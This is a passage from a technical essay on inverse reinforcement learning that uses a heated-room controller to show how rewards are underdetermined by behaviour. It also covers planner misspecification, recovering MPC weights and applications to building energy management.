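for any p₁ and p₂ that keep r + p₁ + b²(P + p₂) positive. The p₁ term penalises departures from the existing law, and the p₂ term is shaping with a quadratic potential. The room's two costs are related in this way:

10.57x² + u² = 1.29(u + 2x)² + 28.57(x² − x_next²)

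The number 28.57 is P from the LQR calculation. The trade-off cost is therefore the trivial cost, rescaled, plus a shaping term.

This also explains why the two gains differ once the room is insulated. In terms of x and u, the shaping term is 28.57(x² − (0.9x + 0.1u)²). In the insulated room, 0.9x + 0.1u is no longer the next deviation, so the terms no longer cancel along a run.

### What a policy determines

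Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the same decomposition holds for any finite system whose controller maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Every reward that explains such a policy π has the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where λ is the weight on the entropy bonus and v can be any function of the state. The logarithm restates the policy, and the rest is shaping. Each choice of v is also the value function for the resulting reward, meaning the best total that a controller can expect from each state. The policy therefore contains no direct information about how valuable the states are.

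Counting gives the same result. With ten temperature bands and three heating levels, a reward consists of 30 numbers, but the policy has only 20 independent probabilities because the three in each band must add up to one. The ten missing numbers are the values of v. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions over a fixed number of steps. In that setting, the reward can also differ wherever the controller has zero probability of going.

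A deterministic controller leaves even more rewards possible, because its log shows only which action is best. Skalse and colleagues show that an analyst can pick any value function, give the chosen actions rewards that match it exactly, and let every other action fall short of it by any positive amount. In the room, the costs |u + 2x| and (u + 2x)⁴ explain the controller as well as (u + 2x)² does. Restricting the search to quadratic costs excludes both before the analyst looks at any data.

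A fixed end time can remove the shaping ambiguity if the reward is the same function at every step. Shaping then leaves the potential of the final state uncancelled, so the controller behaves differently as the end approaches. In a room with a closing time and no final cost, the gain falls to zero at the last step under the trade-off cost but stays at 2 throughout under the trivial cost.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a fixed horizon is enough. They distinguish two levels of identifiability:

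- A reward is weakly identifiable if the data fix the differences in total reward between runs with the same start.
- It is strongly identifiable if the data fix the reward of every state and action up to one shared constant.

Weak identifiability always holds under the maximum-entropy model if the dynamics are deterministic and every run starts in the same state, because a run's log-probability is then its total reward minus a constant. Strong identifiability also requires enough variety among the possible runs.

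Suppose a boiler must alternate between heating and resting. Every run of ten steps then contains five of each, so adding one to the reward for each heating step and subtracting one for each rest step leaves every run's total unchanged. If the boiler may also rest for two steps in a row, runs of the same length can contain different numbers of heating steps, and the original and modified rewards give some runs different totals.

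Kim and colleagues prove the general version using a graph whose points are state-action pairs. If every point can be reached from every other and the horizon is long enough, strong identifiability is possible exactly when no number greater than one divides the length of every cycle. Checking the cycle condition takes time proportional to the number of links in the graph.

Even weak identifiability can fail when the dynamics are random. If the next state is completely random whatever the controller does, the controller's best policy is to choose actions at random, even if one state is far better than the others. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch extend the strong result to random dynamics when the actions have sufficiently varied effects and the analyst knows the final reward.

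### Which uses the ambiguity harms

According to Skalse and colleagues, an ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. In the room example, some of the changes described above pass this test and others do not.

| Change to the cost | Optimal policy in the original room | Optimal policy after the dynamics change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | Same | Same |
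| Multiply by a positive number | Same | Same |
| Shaping that uses the measured next state | Same | Same |
| Shaping computed from the original dynamics | Same | Can differ |
| Extra penalty on departures from u = −2x | Same | Can differ |
| Penalty in states the controller never visits | Same | Can differ if the new system visits them |

Someone who only wants to compute a policy for the same room can therefore ignore all of these. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar point about imitation, where the inferred preferences need not be the true ones if they help reproduce the behaviour. But the reward has to be right when the purpose is to understand what an agent wants. An owner who receives the trivial cost can predict every action the heater takes in that room but learns nothing about comfort or energy.

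Retuning falls between these two purposes. Adding a penalty of u² to the trade-off cost lowers the gain from 2 to 1.32, while adding it to the trivial cost lowers the gain to 1.21. The difference comes entirely from scale, since multiplying the trivial cost by 1.29 before adding the penalty also gives a gain of 1.32. Shaping does no harm here because the room has not changed. An owner who wants to add an electricity tariff to a recovered cost therefore needs to know the scale of that cost, which cannot be inferred from a deterministic controller's behaviour.

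Transfer to new dynamics is the worst case, especially for rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose an analyst stores the right-hand side of the room's identity as a function of x, u and the measured x_next. In the original room, this function equals the trade-off cost, 10.57x² + u², at every step, because the two differ only for combinations of x, u and x_next that cannot occur there. In the insulated room, the optimal gain is 2.00 for the stored function and 2.35 for the trade-off cost.

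Skalse and colleagues prove the much stronger result that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the original data perfectly can take any expected value. They note that this requires letting the reward depend on the next state. Costs that depend only on x and u leave less freedom, but the room example shows that they still leave enough to change the controller.

### Predicting actions without identifying the reward

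An ambiguous reward can still predict behaviour. Jin and colleagues prove this for predictive controllers with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost.

With m inputs, K recorded actions supply Km numbers, so a cost with more than Km unknown coefficients cannot be unique. More data does not always help, because every first action comes from one policy of the form u = Mx + b. With n states, M and b together contain only m(n + 1) numbers, or mn if the cost has no linear terms. Keeping the number of unknown coefficients within both limits is necessary for a unique cost, but not sufficient.

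In the room, the owner's cost might include linear terms for warmth and the price of energy. Fixing the scale leaves three unknown coefficients, but the policy has only two numbers. For a one-step planner, tenants who value each extra degree at 1 have the same effect as a subsidy of 0.1 per unit of heating. If these linear terms are the only unknowns, one exact observation provides all the information about them that can be obtained from the log.

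The main result is that all costs that fit the recorded actions give the same first action throughout the affine hull of the recorded states, including at states the log does not contain. The affine hull of two points is the line through them, and that of three points not on a line is the plane through them. The result holds because two policies of the form u = Mx + b that give the same actions at several points also give the same actions throughout the affine hull of those points.

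Suppose a building has two states, the deviations of its air and wall temperatures, and in every logged reading the wall is one degree colder than the air. The hull is then a line. All costs that fit the log predict the same heating wherever the gap is one degree, however extreme the temperatures. If the gap grows to three degrees, they may disagree. Jin and colleagues bound the error by the difference between the two gains multiplied by the distance from the hull. At a three-degree gap that distance is 1.41, so if the gains differ by 0.5, the predictions differ by at most 0.71 kW. To learn more about the cost, the analyst needs a reading with a different gap, because more readings on the line add no information.

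The guarantee covers only the original dynamics and horizon, and it assumes that the heater never reaches a limit. It doesn't cover the test in which Jin and colleagues shortened the horizon. With two states and one input, the policy had only two numbers, but they tried to recover three entries of Q, so Q was not identifiable by their own counting condition.

The recovered matrix differed from the true one by 0.24, about 11 percent of the true matrix's size. It could still predict the expert's action at every state for the original horizon. The ambiguity in Q probably caused the errors at shorter horizons, which appeared even when the log contained no noise.

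### Remedies and their price

The most common remedy is to restrict the form of the cost. Up to scale, every quadratic cost without linear terms that explains the room's controller belongs to the family

1.29(u + 2x)² + p(x² − (0.9x + 0.1u)²)

with a single free number p. The coefficient of the cross term xu is 5.14 − 0.18p. Excluding cross terms therefore forces p to be 28.57 and leaves the trade-off cost as the only answer. Nothing in the log supports the exclusion. The analyst makes it because a cost that separates comfort from effort is easier to believe.

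With more states, excluding cross terms may not be enough. Zhang and Ringh give an example with two states, in which

x₁,next = x₁ + u and x₂,next = x₁ + x₂

and the cost is x₂² + u². For small positive α, adding α(x₁² + 2x₁x₂) leaves the gain unchanged. The added term equals α(x₂,next² − x₂²), so it is shaping once again. It contains no cross term with u because the action reaches x₂ only after a delay of one step. Many buildings have this structure, since a heater warms the air first and the walls later.

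Restricting the reward to a narrower form may exclude the true reward. A reward that depends only on the state is often identifiable, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give exact conditions for this. They also show that a quadratic reward of this kind can explain a noisy linear controller only at one particular gain. In the heated room, that gain is 9, which removes the whole deviation in one step, so no quadratic reward on temperature alone explains a gain of 2.

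Normalising is a milder restriction. Jin and colleagues require the diagonal entries of R to add up to one, and Yu and Ni require them to add up to the number of inputs. Either rule selects one cost function from each set of rescaled copies without excluding any behaviour. However, the weights are then only relative, so an owner cannot add a real tariff to them.

Observing the controller under several dynamics is a more informative remedy. In the insulated room, a gain of 2.35 would indicate the trade-off cost, and a gain of 2.00 the trivial one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that two policies for the same reward usually identify it up to a constant if the dynamics or discount factors differ enough. In the linear-quadratic case, each policy restricts the cost's quadratic coefficients to a line, and changing the discount factor always makes the two lines cross at a single point.

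One test used a random system with ten states and five actions. A reward fitted to one policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, reproduced that policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. Adding a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25 recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

A second environment helps identify the reward only if it differs from the first in a relevant way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails when shaping the true reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same wrong reward. This can happen if two buildings differ only in how the outdoor weather changes, while their rooms respond identically to current conditions. Shaping with a potential that depends only on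 indoor temperature then changes the reward in the same way in both buildings, without changing the optimal controller in either.

A small difference in the dynamics does not help much either. If the second room's coefficient were 0.91 instead of 0.95, the optimal gain for the trade-off cost would be 2.07, and a three percent measurement error could hide its difference from 2.00.

The controller must also re-optimise for each environment, which a fixed thermostat does not do. An analyst who assumed that the thermostat did so would conclude that it minimises the trivial cost. That conclusion correctly describes a device that only follows its rule, but the analyst would not learn what the installer wanted.

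Asking people to compare runs can supply information about the reward that behaviour lacks. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who repeatedly compares short fragments of runs and makes more mistakes when the fragments are close in value. With unlimited comparisons, the error rates determine the reward of every possible step, including its scale. This result relies heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes. If the person made no mistakes, the answers would only rank the fragments, which gives less information.

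The remaining option is to report the ambiguity. In the room's family of costs, every p from 0 to 65.6 gives a nonnegative cost, and the corresponding optimal gains in the insulated room range from 2.00 to 2.74. That range is more useful to an engineer than the single figure 2.35 because it shows how much the prediction depends on excluding cross terms.

A Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to each p in the range. The analyst starts with probabilities chosen before seeing the data, called the prior, and updates them in proportion to how well each p explains the log. Here every p explains the log equally well, so the updated probabilities, called the posterior, are the same as the prior, however long the log is. The posterior is therefore informative about the gain, but for p it reflects only the analyst's assumptions. Publishing the prior with the posterior lets readers see which conclusions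 come from the log and which come from the assumptions.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing two rewards number by number is misleading, since rescaling or shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different. Gleave and colleagues proposed the EPIC distance in 2020 to avoid this problem. It first removes shaping by subtracting averages of the reward over a fixed distribution of states and actions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which constants and scale don't affect, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

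EPIC does not use the system's dynamics, so it gives a positive distance between the room's two costs even though they are equivalent in the original room. Later measures take the dynamics into account. Wulfe and colleagues' DARD distance, from 2022, uses an approximate model of them. Skalse and Abate use STARC metrics, which put each reward into a standard form, rescale it to a standard size and measure the distance between the results.

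One way to obtain the standard form is to use the total cost of a reference policy, such as leaving the heating alone, from each state as the shaping potential. In the original room, the trade-off cost then becomes 10.01xu + 1.56u² and the trivial cost becomes 7.79xu + 1.21u². These are multiples of each other, so the distance after rescaling is zero. In the insulated room, they become 20.60xu + 2.08u² and 11.79xu + 1.41u², which are not multiples, so the distance is positive. Anyone who intends to re-optimise a recovered reward should therefore measure its distance from the alternatives under the dynamics of the building where the resulting controller will run.

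## What happens when the controller does not fit the assumptions

Even when a controller meets every assumption, many rewards can be consistent with its behavior. If an assumption is false, the method may instead return a precise but wrong reward, and a longer log will add precision without correcting the error.

### Separating a reward from a planner's faults

To infer a reward from behaviour, an inverse method needs a rule that connects the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this rule the planner. A planner p turns a reward R into a policy π = p(R), including any systematic mistakes the agent makes in pursuing R. Analysts usually assume that p is a perfect optimiser, perhaps with some random noise. If they leave p open, the policy does not restrict the reward, because for any reward there is a planner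 that turns it into π.

In the heated room, all of these pairs produce the law u = −2x:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | −(10.57x² + u²) |
| Minimises total reward | 10.57x² + u² |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 if u = −2x, otherwise 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 if u = −2x, otherwise 0 |
| Ignores the reward and applies u = −2x | 0 everywhere |

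On the second reading, the owner wants extreme temperatures and large heating bills, and the controller does as badly as possible at providing them. Observing the controller in an insulated room would not help, because the first two pairs predict the same gain in every room. Without assumptions about the planner, acting on an inferred reward can also lead to a large loss. For any policy, there is a reward under which it falls short of the optimum by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

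Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair that the shortest computer program can describe, does not solve this problem. Any pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The last three pairs in the table add only a few symbols to that program, so they are among the simplest. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few symbols, so the second pair is about as simple as the first.

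Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the pair of planner and reward function that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the policy. A reasonable account of a person's behaviour has to include which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is, and the policy alone does not determine this. They conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

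One objection to the informal step is that human behaviour, like human biases, is complex, and the shortest program that generates it may be the reasonable planner applied to the reasonable reward. The pairs that merely restate the policy would then be slightly longer, so a search for the simplest pair would find the reasonable one first. Another objection is that the same argument might count against using simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. A physicist could describe the history of the universe with trivial laws and a starting condition that lists every event.

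This objection is less effective against the reversed pair, which is only a few symbols longer than the original. The two pairs also predict the same behaviour in every experiment, and differ only in what someone should do to help the owner. Asking the owner would settle which pair is right only if the analyst assumes that the owner is sincere and knows what they want, which is itself a normative assumption. An analyst could also try to learn the planner from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

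Engineered controllers are an easier case than people. In MPC the planner is code, and an engineer can check whether the solver minimises or maximises. For a trained policy, the training algorithm is usually on record, although training may have stopped early. A fixed thermostat contains no planner, so the pairs in the table are only different descriptions of the same device. If anyone had a purpose, it was the installer, and the argument about people fully applies to them.

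### A thermostat with a deadband

Many thermostats can only switch a heater on or off, and they do so at two thresholds. Suppose the setpoint is 20 degrees, and the heater comes on at 19 and goes off at 21. The range between the thresholds is the deadband. Within it, the heater may still be running at 20.5 degrees, when the room is already too warm, or still be off at 19.5, when the room is too cold.

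If the room warms and cools at the same speed, the heater is on for half of the readings at every temperature inside the deadband. A regression of heating on temperature then gives a gain of zero, which the LQR formula converts to a comfort weight of zero. The analyst would conclude that the owner does not care about comfort, even though the device always keeps the room within a degree of the setpoint.

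Both the state and the cost are incomplete. *Data-driven control of micro-climate in buildings* (Haji Hosseinloo, Ryzhov and colleagues, 2020) describes an on-off heater whose objective has three terms: energy used, squared deviation from the setpoint, and a fixed penalty for each switch, which represents noise and wear. The paper also adds the heater's current status to the state. The thermostat then has a consistent policy, since at 20.5 degrees it leaves the heater on if it is on and off if it is off.

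Once the cost includes switching, the width of the deadband implies a size for that penalty. Suppose the thresholds are w degrees either side of the setpoint and the temperature moves at s degrees per hour in both directions. The average squared deviation is w²/3, and the heater switches s/(2w) times an hour. With a comfort weight c and a switching penalty k, the hourly cost is

cw²/3 + ks/(2w)

Energy use is almost the same for any w, because the average temperature does not change, so the formula omits it. The cost is lowest when

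k/c = 4w³/(3s)

With w = 1 and s = 2, one switch counts as much as 40 minutes spent one degree from the setpoint. Halving the deadband reduces that equivalent time to 5 minutes. If k were zero, the best deadband would have zero width, so a cost function without a switching term makes every such thermostat look irrational. The fitted k also includes the effect of any other reason for the deadband, such as a noisy sensor or a heat pump that needs a minimum running time.

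*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats such omissions as inevitable because the features will always miss some of what the expert cares about. The log can also omit information the controller used. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's near-optimal decision can look poor when the record lacks something the doctor saw. Their method finds the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. In a building, if these changes all fell in the early morning, an engineer might suspect the controller had been using a weather forecast.

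### Wrong dynamics and wrong discounting

Suppose the analyst believes that the heated room keeps 95 percent of its temperature deviation from one step to the next, when it actually keeps 90 percent. The formulas then give P = 26.67 and q = 7.67, whereas the correct q is 10.57. The recovered q is too low because deviations last longer in the assumed model, so a smaller weight on comfort is enough to produce the same gain of 2.

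The table shows how q changes with the analyst's assumptions. The last column gives the optimal gain in the real room for the recovered q, with an infinite horizon and no discounting.

| Assumption in the fit | Recovered q | Resulting gain in the real room |
|---|---|---|
| All correct (a = 0.9, b = 0.1, endless horizon, no discounting) | 10.57 | 2.00 |
| a = 0.95 | 7.67 | 1.66 |
| a = 0.95 and b = 0.125 | 7.66 | 1.66 |
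| Discount factor of 0.99 | 10.86 | 2.03 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 13.75 | 2.31 |
| Planner counts only the next four temperatures | 11.96 | 2.14 |
| Planner counts only the next two temperatures | 16.88 | 2.57 |
| Planner counts only the next temperature | 28.57 | 3.32 |

Solving the forward problem again does not reveal a wrong model if the analyst uses the same model that was used to recover q. With a = 0.95 and q = 7.67, the optimal gain is 2, which matches the log. Comparing predicted with recorded temperatures works better, since this model predicts that 75 percent of a deviation will remain after one step, while in the log 70 percent remains. But the model with a = 0.95 and b = 0.125 predicts 70 percent and would pass this test, although its q is just as wrong.

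In this example, small errors in the assumptions cause fairly small errors in the weight. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this is not guaranteed in general. They measure errors in the reward with a STARC metric, on which two rewards have a distance of 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the order is reversed. For agents that are optimal, noisily optimal, or optimal with an entropy bonus, if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, the error in the reward cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

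The reason is that shaping depends on the discount factor. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 treats two costs as equivalent if they differ by c(0.99x_next² − x²), for any number c. If the controller's discount factor is really 0.98, that difference is a harmless shaping term plus 0.01c·x_next², which is a real penalty on temperature. With c = 10,000, the penalty is 100x_next², about ten times the room's comfort weight. The errors in the table stay modest because the family qx² + u² contains no such pairs of costs. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards in this way may avoid some of their negative results, if the restricted family still contains the true reward.

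Another of their theorems shows that, for models in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward, there is no general guarantee that a small error in the observed policy will cause only a small error in the inferred reward. Suppose a controller chooses between two schedules that differ by one unit of energy. If each unit used earns a reward of −0.01, the maximum-entropy model predicts the lower-energy schedule on 50.25 percent of days. If each unit earns 0.01 instead, the figure is 49.75 percent. The two rewards are exact opposites, but their policies differ by only half a percentage point. The theorem relies on the existence of such cases. It is less worrying for a controller that chooses the lower-energy schedule on 95 percent of days, since a small error could not reverse the preference.

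*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) reports that assuming exact optimality is not robust to any misspecification, while assuming noisy optimality is robust to many kinds, and the entropy-bonus model falls in between. Misjudging the amount of noise is harmless for most purposes because it only rescales the recovered reward. The paper cites 2021 experiments in which Chan and colleagues found that wrong behavioural models could cause large errors in the reward, and that the errors shrank as the models improved. It also cites Freedman and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that being wrong about which options the agent has can be catastrophic.

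Villin and colleagues measure how well the recovered reward performs and reach a milder conclusion. If some reward close to the true one explains the expert, the recovered reward transfers to new dynamics about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. Similarly, in the room example, a q of 7.67 is 27 percent too low, but the resulting gain of 1.66 raises the total cost by only about 1 percent. Even the value of 28.57 raises it by only 12 percent. In this example, wrong assumptions affect the explanation of the controller more than the performance of a new controller built from the recovered cost.

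### MPC programs whose true weights are known

The planning horizon has the largest effect in the table. Each additional temperature the planner counts brings q closer to 10.57, and with ten temperatures q is within half a percent of that value. A constant gain of 2 fits all these horizons exactly, so the right horizon has to come from the controller's code or documentation.

A poor fit can sometimes reveal a wrong assumption about how the controller plans. Jin and colleagues took a noise-free log from a controller that replans at every step and treated it as a single plan. The best fit still missed the recorded actions by a root-mean-square error of 0.07. In a noisy log, a mismatch of that kind would be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

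In *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (December 2025), Porcari, Materassi and Formentin tested how much the horizon matters in practice. They wanted to explain black-box controllers, but used MPC programs in the experiments so that they could compare the recovered weights with the true ones. Their method describes the system near an operating point with a linear model, then searches for the weights of an LQR problem with no final cost whose optimal runs stay as close as possible to the recorded ones.

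The first system had two states and two inputs, all without limits. Porcari and colleagues used two MPCs with the same weights, one that planned ten steps ahead and one that planned five. For each, they recorded 30 noisy runs of 30 steps from random starting points.

| Weight | True value | Recovered, horizon 10 | Recovered, horizon 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 0.3 | 0.265 | 0.014 |
| Second state | 0.1 | 0.112 | 0.041 |
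| Off-diagonal entry for the two states | 0 | 0.015 | −0.020 |
| First input | 1 | 0.988 | 1.060 |
| Second input | 1 | 1.012 | 0.949 |

When the model predictive controller (MPC) plans ten steps ahead, the recovered weights are close to the true ones. When it plans only five steps ahead, the recovered weight on the first state is about a twentieth of the true value, and the ranking of the two states by weight is reversed. The fit assumes that the controller plans to the end of the run, but this MPC ignores costs more than five steps ahead. Those costs are large because the system is unstable. Without control, its deviations grow by about 22 percent a step on average.

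The second system was a simulated inverted pendulum. The MPC planned five steps ahead, only a tenth of a second, with weights of 1,000 on the angle, 100 on the speed and 1 on the control effort. Porcari and colleagues fixed the effort weight at 1 and recovered the other two weights near two positions.

| Weight | True value | Upright | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 1,000 | 11.7 | 12.9 |
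| Speed | 100 | 28.3 | 19.2 |
| Off-diagonal entry | 0 | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| Angle, with the off-diagonal entry fixed at zero | 1,000 | 63.9 | 29.1 |
| Speed, with the off-diagonal entry fixed at zero | 100 | 49.0 | 19.6 |

None of the recovered values is close to its true value. Fixing the off-diagonal entry at zero, as in the true cost, again gives the angle more weight than the speed, but the upright ratio is 1.3 instead of 10. The restricted cost also reproduces the recorded motion less accurately than the unrestricted one.

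The unrestricted upright cost is almost exactly (3.42 × angle + 5.32 × speed)². It is therefore zero at any tilt if the pendulum is swinging back at 0.64 radians per second for each radian of tilt. This cost better describes a way of returning to the upright position than a trade-off between angle and speed.

Porcari and colleagues defend the unrestricted result as a more accurate description of the "actual cost being optimized", because an LQR controller with the recovered weights follows the short-horizon MPC's trajectories more closely than one with the written weights. That is a good reason to use the recovered cost to predict the existing behaviour. But the MPC minimises the cost in its code. The recovered cost is the one that a controller with a longer horizon would need to move in the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes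 the general point that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the reward it implies is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

A cost recovered with the wrong horizon can match a controller's present behaviour but mispredict the effect of changing the controller. In the heated room, the MPC that plans five steps ahead with q = 10.57 has a gain of 1.84. An infinite-horizon fit to its log gives q = 9.2, which reproduces that gain. If the owner then doubles the weight on heating effort, the MPC's gain falls to 1.11, but the recovered cost predicts 1.20. If the owner lengthens the horizon instead, the MPC's gain rises towards 2, but the recovered cost predicts no change.

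The recovered cost can still be useful to the designer. An engineer who wrote weights of 0.3 and 0.1 and recovered 0.014 and 0.041 would learn that the horizon is too short for the controller to make the intended trade-off. Someone with only the log could not compare the two sets of weights and might conclude that the second state mattered more to the designer.

### Policies trained on known rewards

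Language models provide another test, because developers often train them with an explicit reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, one model scores the text that another produces, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, on a reward for avoiding toxic text, then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. The recovered reward is a sum of the model's internal features, weighted so that non-toxic outputs score higher than toxic ones.

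In a simplified version, the model only had to complete sentences with an adjective. The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, but its rank correlation with the true reward (Kendall's tau) was only 0.40. Ignoring ties, this means the two rewards put about 70 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance.

In the main experiment, the recovered rewards classified 84 percent of texts correctly for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one, slightly better than the true reward. A perfect recovery would have reproduced the true reward's mistakes, so these figures measure agreement with human toxicity labels more than agreement with the training objective. The experiment was also an easier test than auditing an unfamiliar model, because the analysts had sorted the training examples by toxicity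 beforehand, which required already knowing the objective.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4 percent before training, 6.7 percent after training on the true reward and 6.2 percent after training on the recovered reward. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 percent. The last two are close, but the original training had changed the larger model so little that there was not much to recover. When the original training had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model raised toxicity to 16.5 percent.

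Sixty rounds of fitting produced 60 different rewards for the smaller model. Eight of them separated toxic from non-toxic text about equally well, although some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a user can choose the reward that suits the task, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which reward the developer used.

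Later work relies more on retraining to test recovered rewards. *IR³* (2026) notes that a recovered reward can correlate highly with the true one on average and still differ where it most affects training, so the important test is to train a policy on the recovered reward and compare it with the original policy. Policies trained on the paper's recovered rewards kept 96 to 99 percent of the original improvement, and their scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed within half a percent of the originals.

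*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) recovers rewards as computer code. A language model proposes reward programs, and an evolutionary search improves them using the expert's recorded runs. On simulated robots, simple instruction-following tasks and phone tasks, the rewards led to strong policies, including in comparison with reinforcement learning on the true rewards. An engineer can also read the code and notice, for instance, that a heating objective has no term for switching. But the program may be only one of many that fit the recorded runs.

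### When the controller works too well

A good controller keeps the room close to its setpoint, where the log is least informative. The bias from a separate, noisy thermometer grows as the true deviations shrink. In a calm week, the variance of the true deviations might only equal the variance of the thermometer's errors. The gain would then appear to be 1 instead of 2, and the recovered q would fall to 3.5. The owner would seem to care only a third as much about comfort, even though neither the owner nor the controller had changed.

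Systems with several states have a further problem, because their deviations tend to settle into a fixed pattern as they shrink. After an hour or so, a building's wall temperature might always be off by twice as much as its air temperature, so each later reading is a multiple of the previous one. If the cost has no linear terms, a result Jin and colleagues proved about redundant readings implies that a month of such data, without noise, provides no more information than a single reading.

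The remedy is to disturb the system deliberately. In the pendulum experiment, Porcari and colleagues started each run from a random position and randomly varied the target angle with a standard deviation of 0.05 radians. In a building, an engineer could move the setpoint by half a degree at random times for a few days. If the controller applies u = −2(x − target) and the log includes the target, the heating is no longer a fixed multiple of the temperature. The engineer can then distinguish a from b, which is impossible from a log with a constant setpoint.

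### Checks to run before trusting a recovered reward

Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously and examining learned rewards carefully. For a building controller, most of the useful checks need only the log, a simulator and a few days of setpoint changes.

1. Look for similar states with different actions. In a log from a deterministic controller, these point to a missing input or to memory inside the device, such as the on-off status of a heater with a deadband.
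2. Test the building model on days with setpoint changes that the fit did not use, because ordinary operation can hide errors in the effect of heating.
3. Repeat the fit with every plausible horizon, discount factor and set of dynamics, and report the range of weights. If one state matters more than another at a horizon of ten and less at a horizon of five, the ranking depends on the assumption.
4. Run the whole procedure on a substitute controller with known weights, in a simulator of the same building, with the same sensor noise and length of log. If the known weights do not come back, there is little reason to trust the weights from the real controller. Success is weaker evidence, because the real controller may not plan in the same way as the substitute.
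5. Change one feature at a time and see whether the recovered cost responds sensibly. Joselowitz and colleagues did this by adding toxic words to harmless sentences, which made the reward negative. In a building, more discomfort at the same energy use should raise the cost. The cost with cross terms that explained a gain of 12 would fail a similar test on energy use.
6. Re-optimise the recovered cost and compare the result with the existing controller under conditions that the fit did not include, such as a lower limit on heating power. For an MPC program, an engineer can also change the horizon in both and see whether they still agree. A fixed thermostat cannot re-optimise, so a disagreement in a different building would not show that the recovered cost was wrong.

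## Rewards recovered from building controllers

A building's controller has usually produced years of logs by the time anyone considers replacing it. Chen, Cai and Bergés (2020) note in *Gnu-RL* that most heating and cooling systems still run on simple rules or feedback, and that automation systems already record the temperatures and the controller's actions.

Reinforcement learning could in principle find a better policy, but it learns by trial and error, and its mistakes affect the building's occupants. Dey, Marzullo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning building control approach harnessing imitation learning*, estimate that training takes between 4 weeks and 40 years of data, depending on the task. Chen and colleagues cite a learner that needed 5 million steps, or 47.5 simulated years, to match an ordinary feedback controller. Dey and Henze, in *Recommendations to Make Reinforcement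 Learning Practical in Building Control Applications*, advise against putting an untrained agent in charge of a commercial building, because its exploration could damage equipment and leave people uncomfortable for months.

Training in a simulator avoids this, but every building needs its own simulator. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that modelling can take up to 75 percent of the time and resources of an MPC project. The existing controller's logs take no extra work to produce and come from the building being controlled.

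*Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that building data come from deterministic policies and cover only a small part of the possible states and actions. When Dey and Henze trained an agent only on logs from rule-based control, its performance was unacceptable. Such training also requires a reward for every logged step, so someone must have measured energy use and discomfort. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward instead. Dey and Henze recommend it for buildings with more than three months of data from a given season, even if nobody measured either.

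The recovered reward is meant to give a learning agent a safe starting point, rather than to explain the controller to its owner. Dey and colleagues describe rule-based controllers as adequate but usually sub-optimal, so nobody expects the reward recovered from one to be the right objective.

### Three months of rule-based control

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Control for Building Energy Management* (2023), by Dey, Marzullo and Henze, treats a rule-based controller as the expert. Dey and Henze later summarised the procedure:

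1. Collect three months of data from an existing building that runs on rules.
2. Extract a reward function from the data.
3. Use that reward to compute the value function.
4. Teach the value function to a reinforcement learning agent, so that its policy resembles the rules.
5. Let the agent control the building and improve from there.

In the heated room, an agent picks the heating u at each step that minimises u² plus the value function, its estimate of all later costs. If that estimate starts at zero, the agent leaves the heating alone, however cold the room is. With the recovered estimate of 28.57x² for the next temperature, it chooses u = −2x from the first step, as the existing controller does, before it has tried anything.

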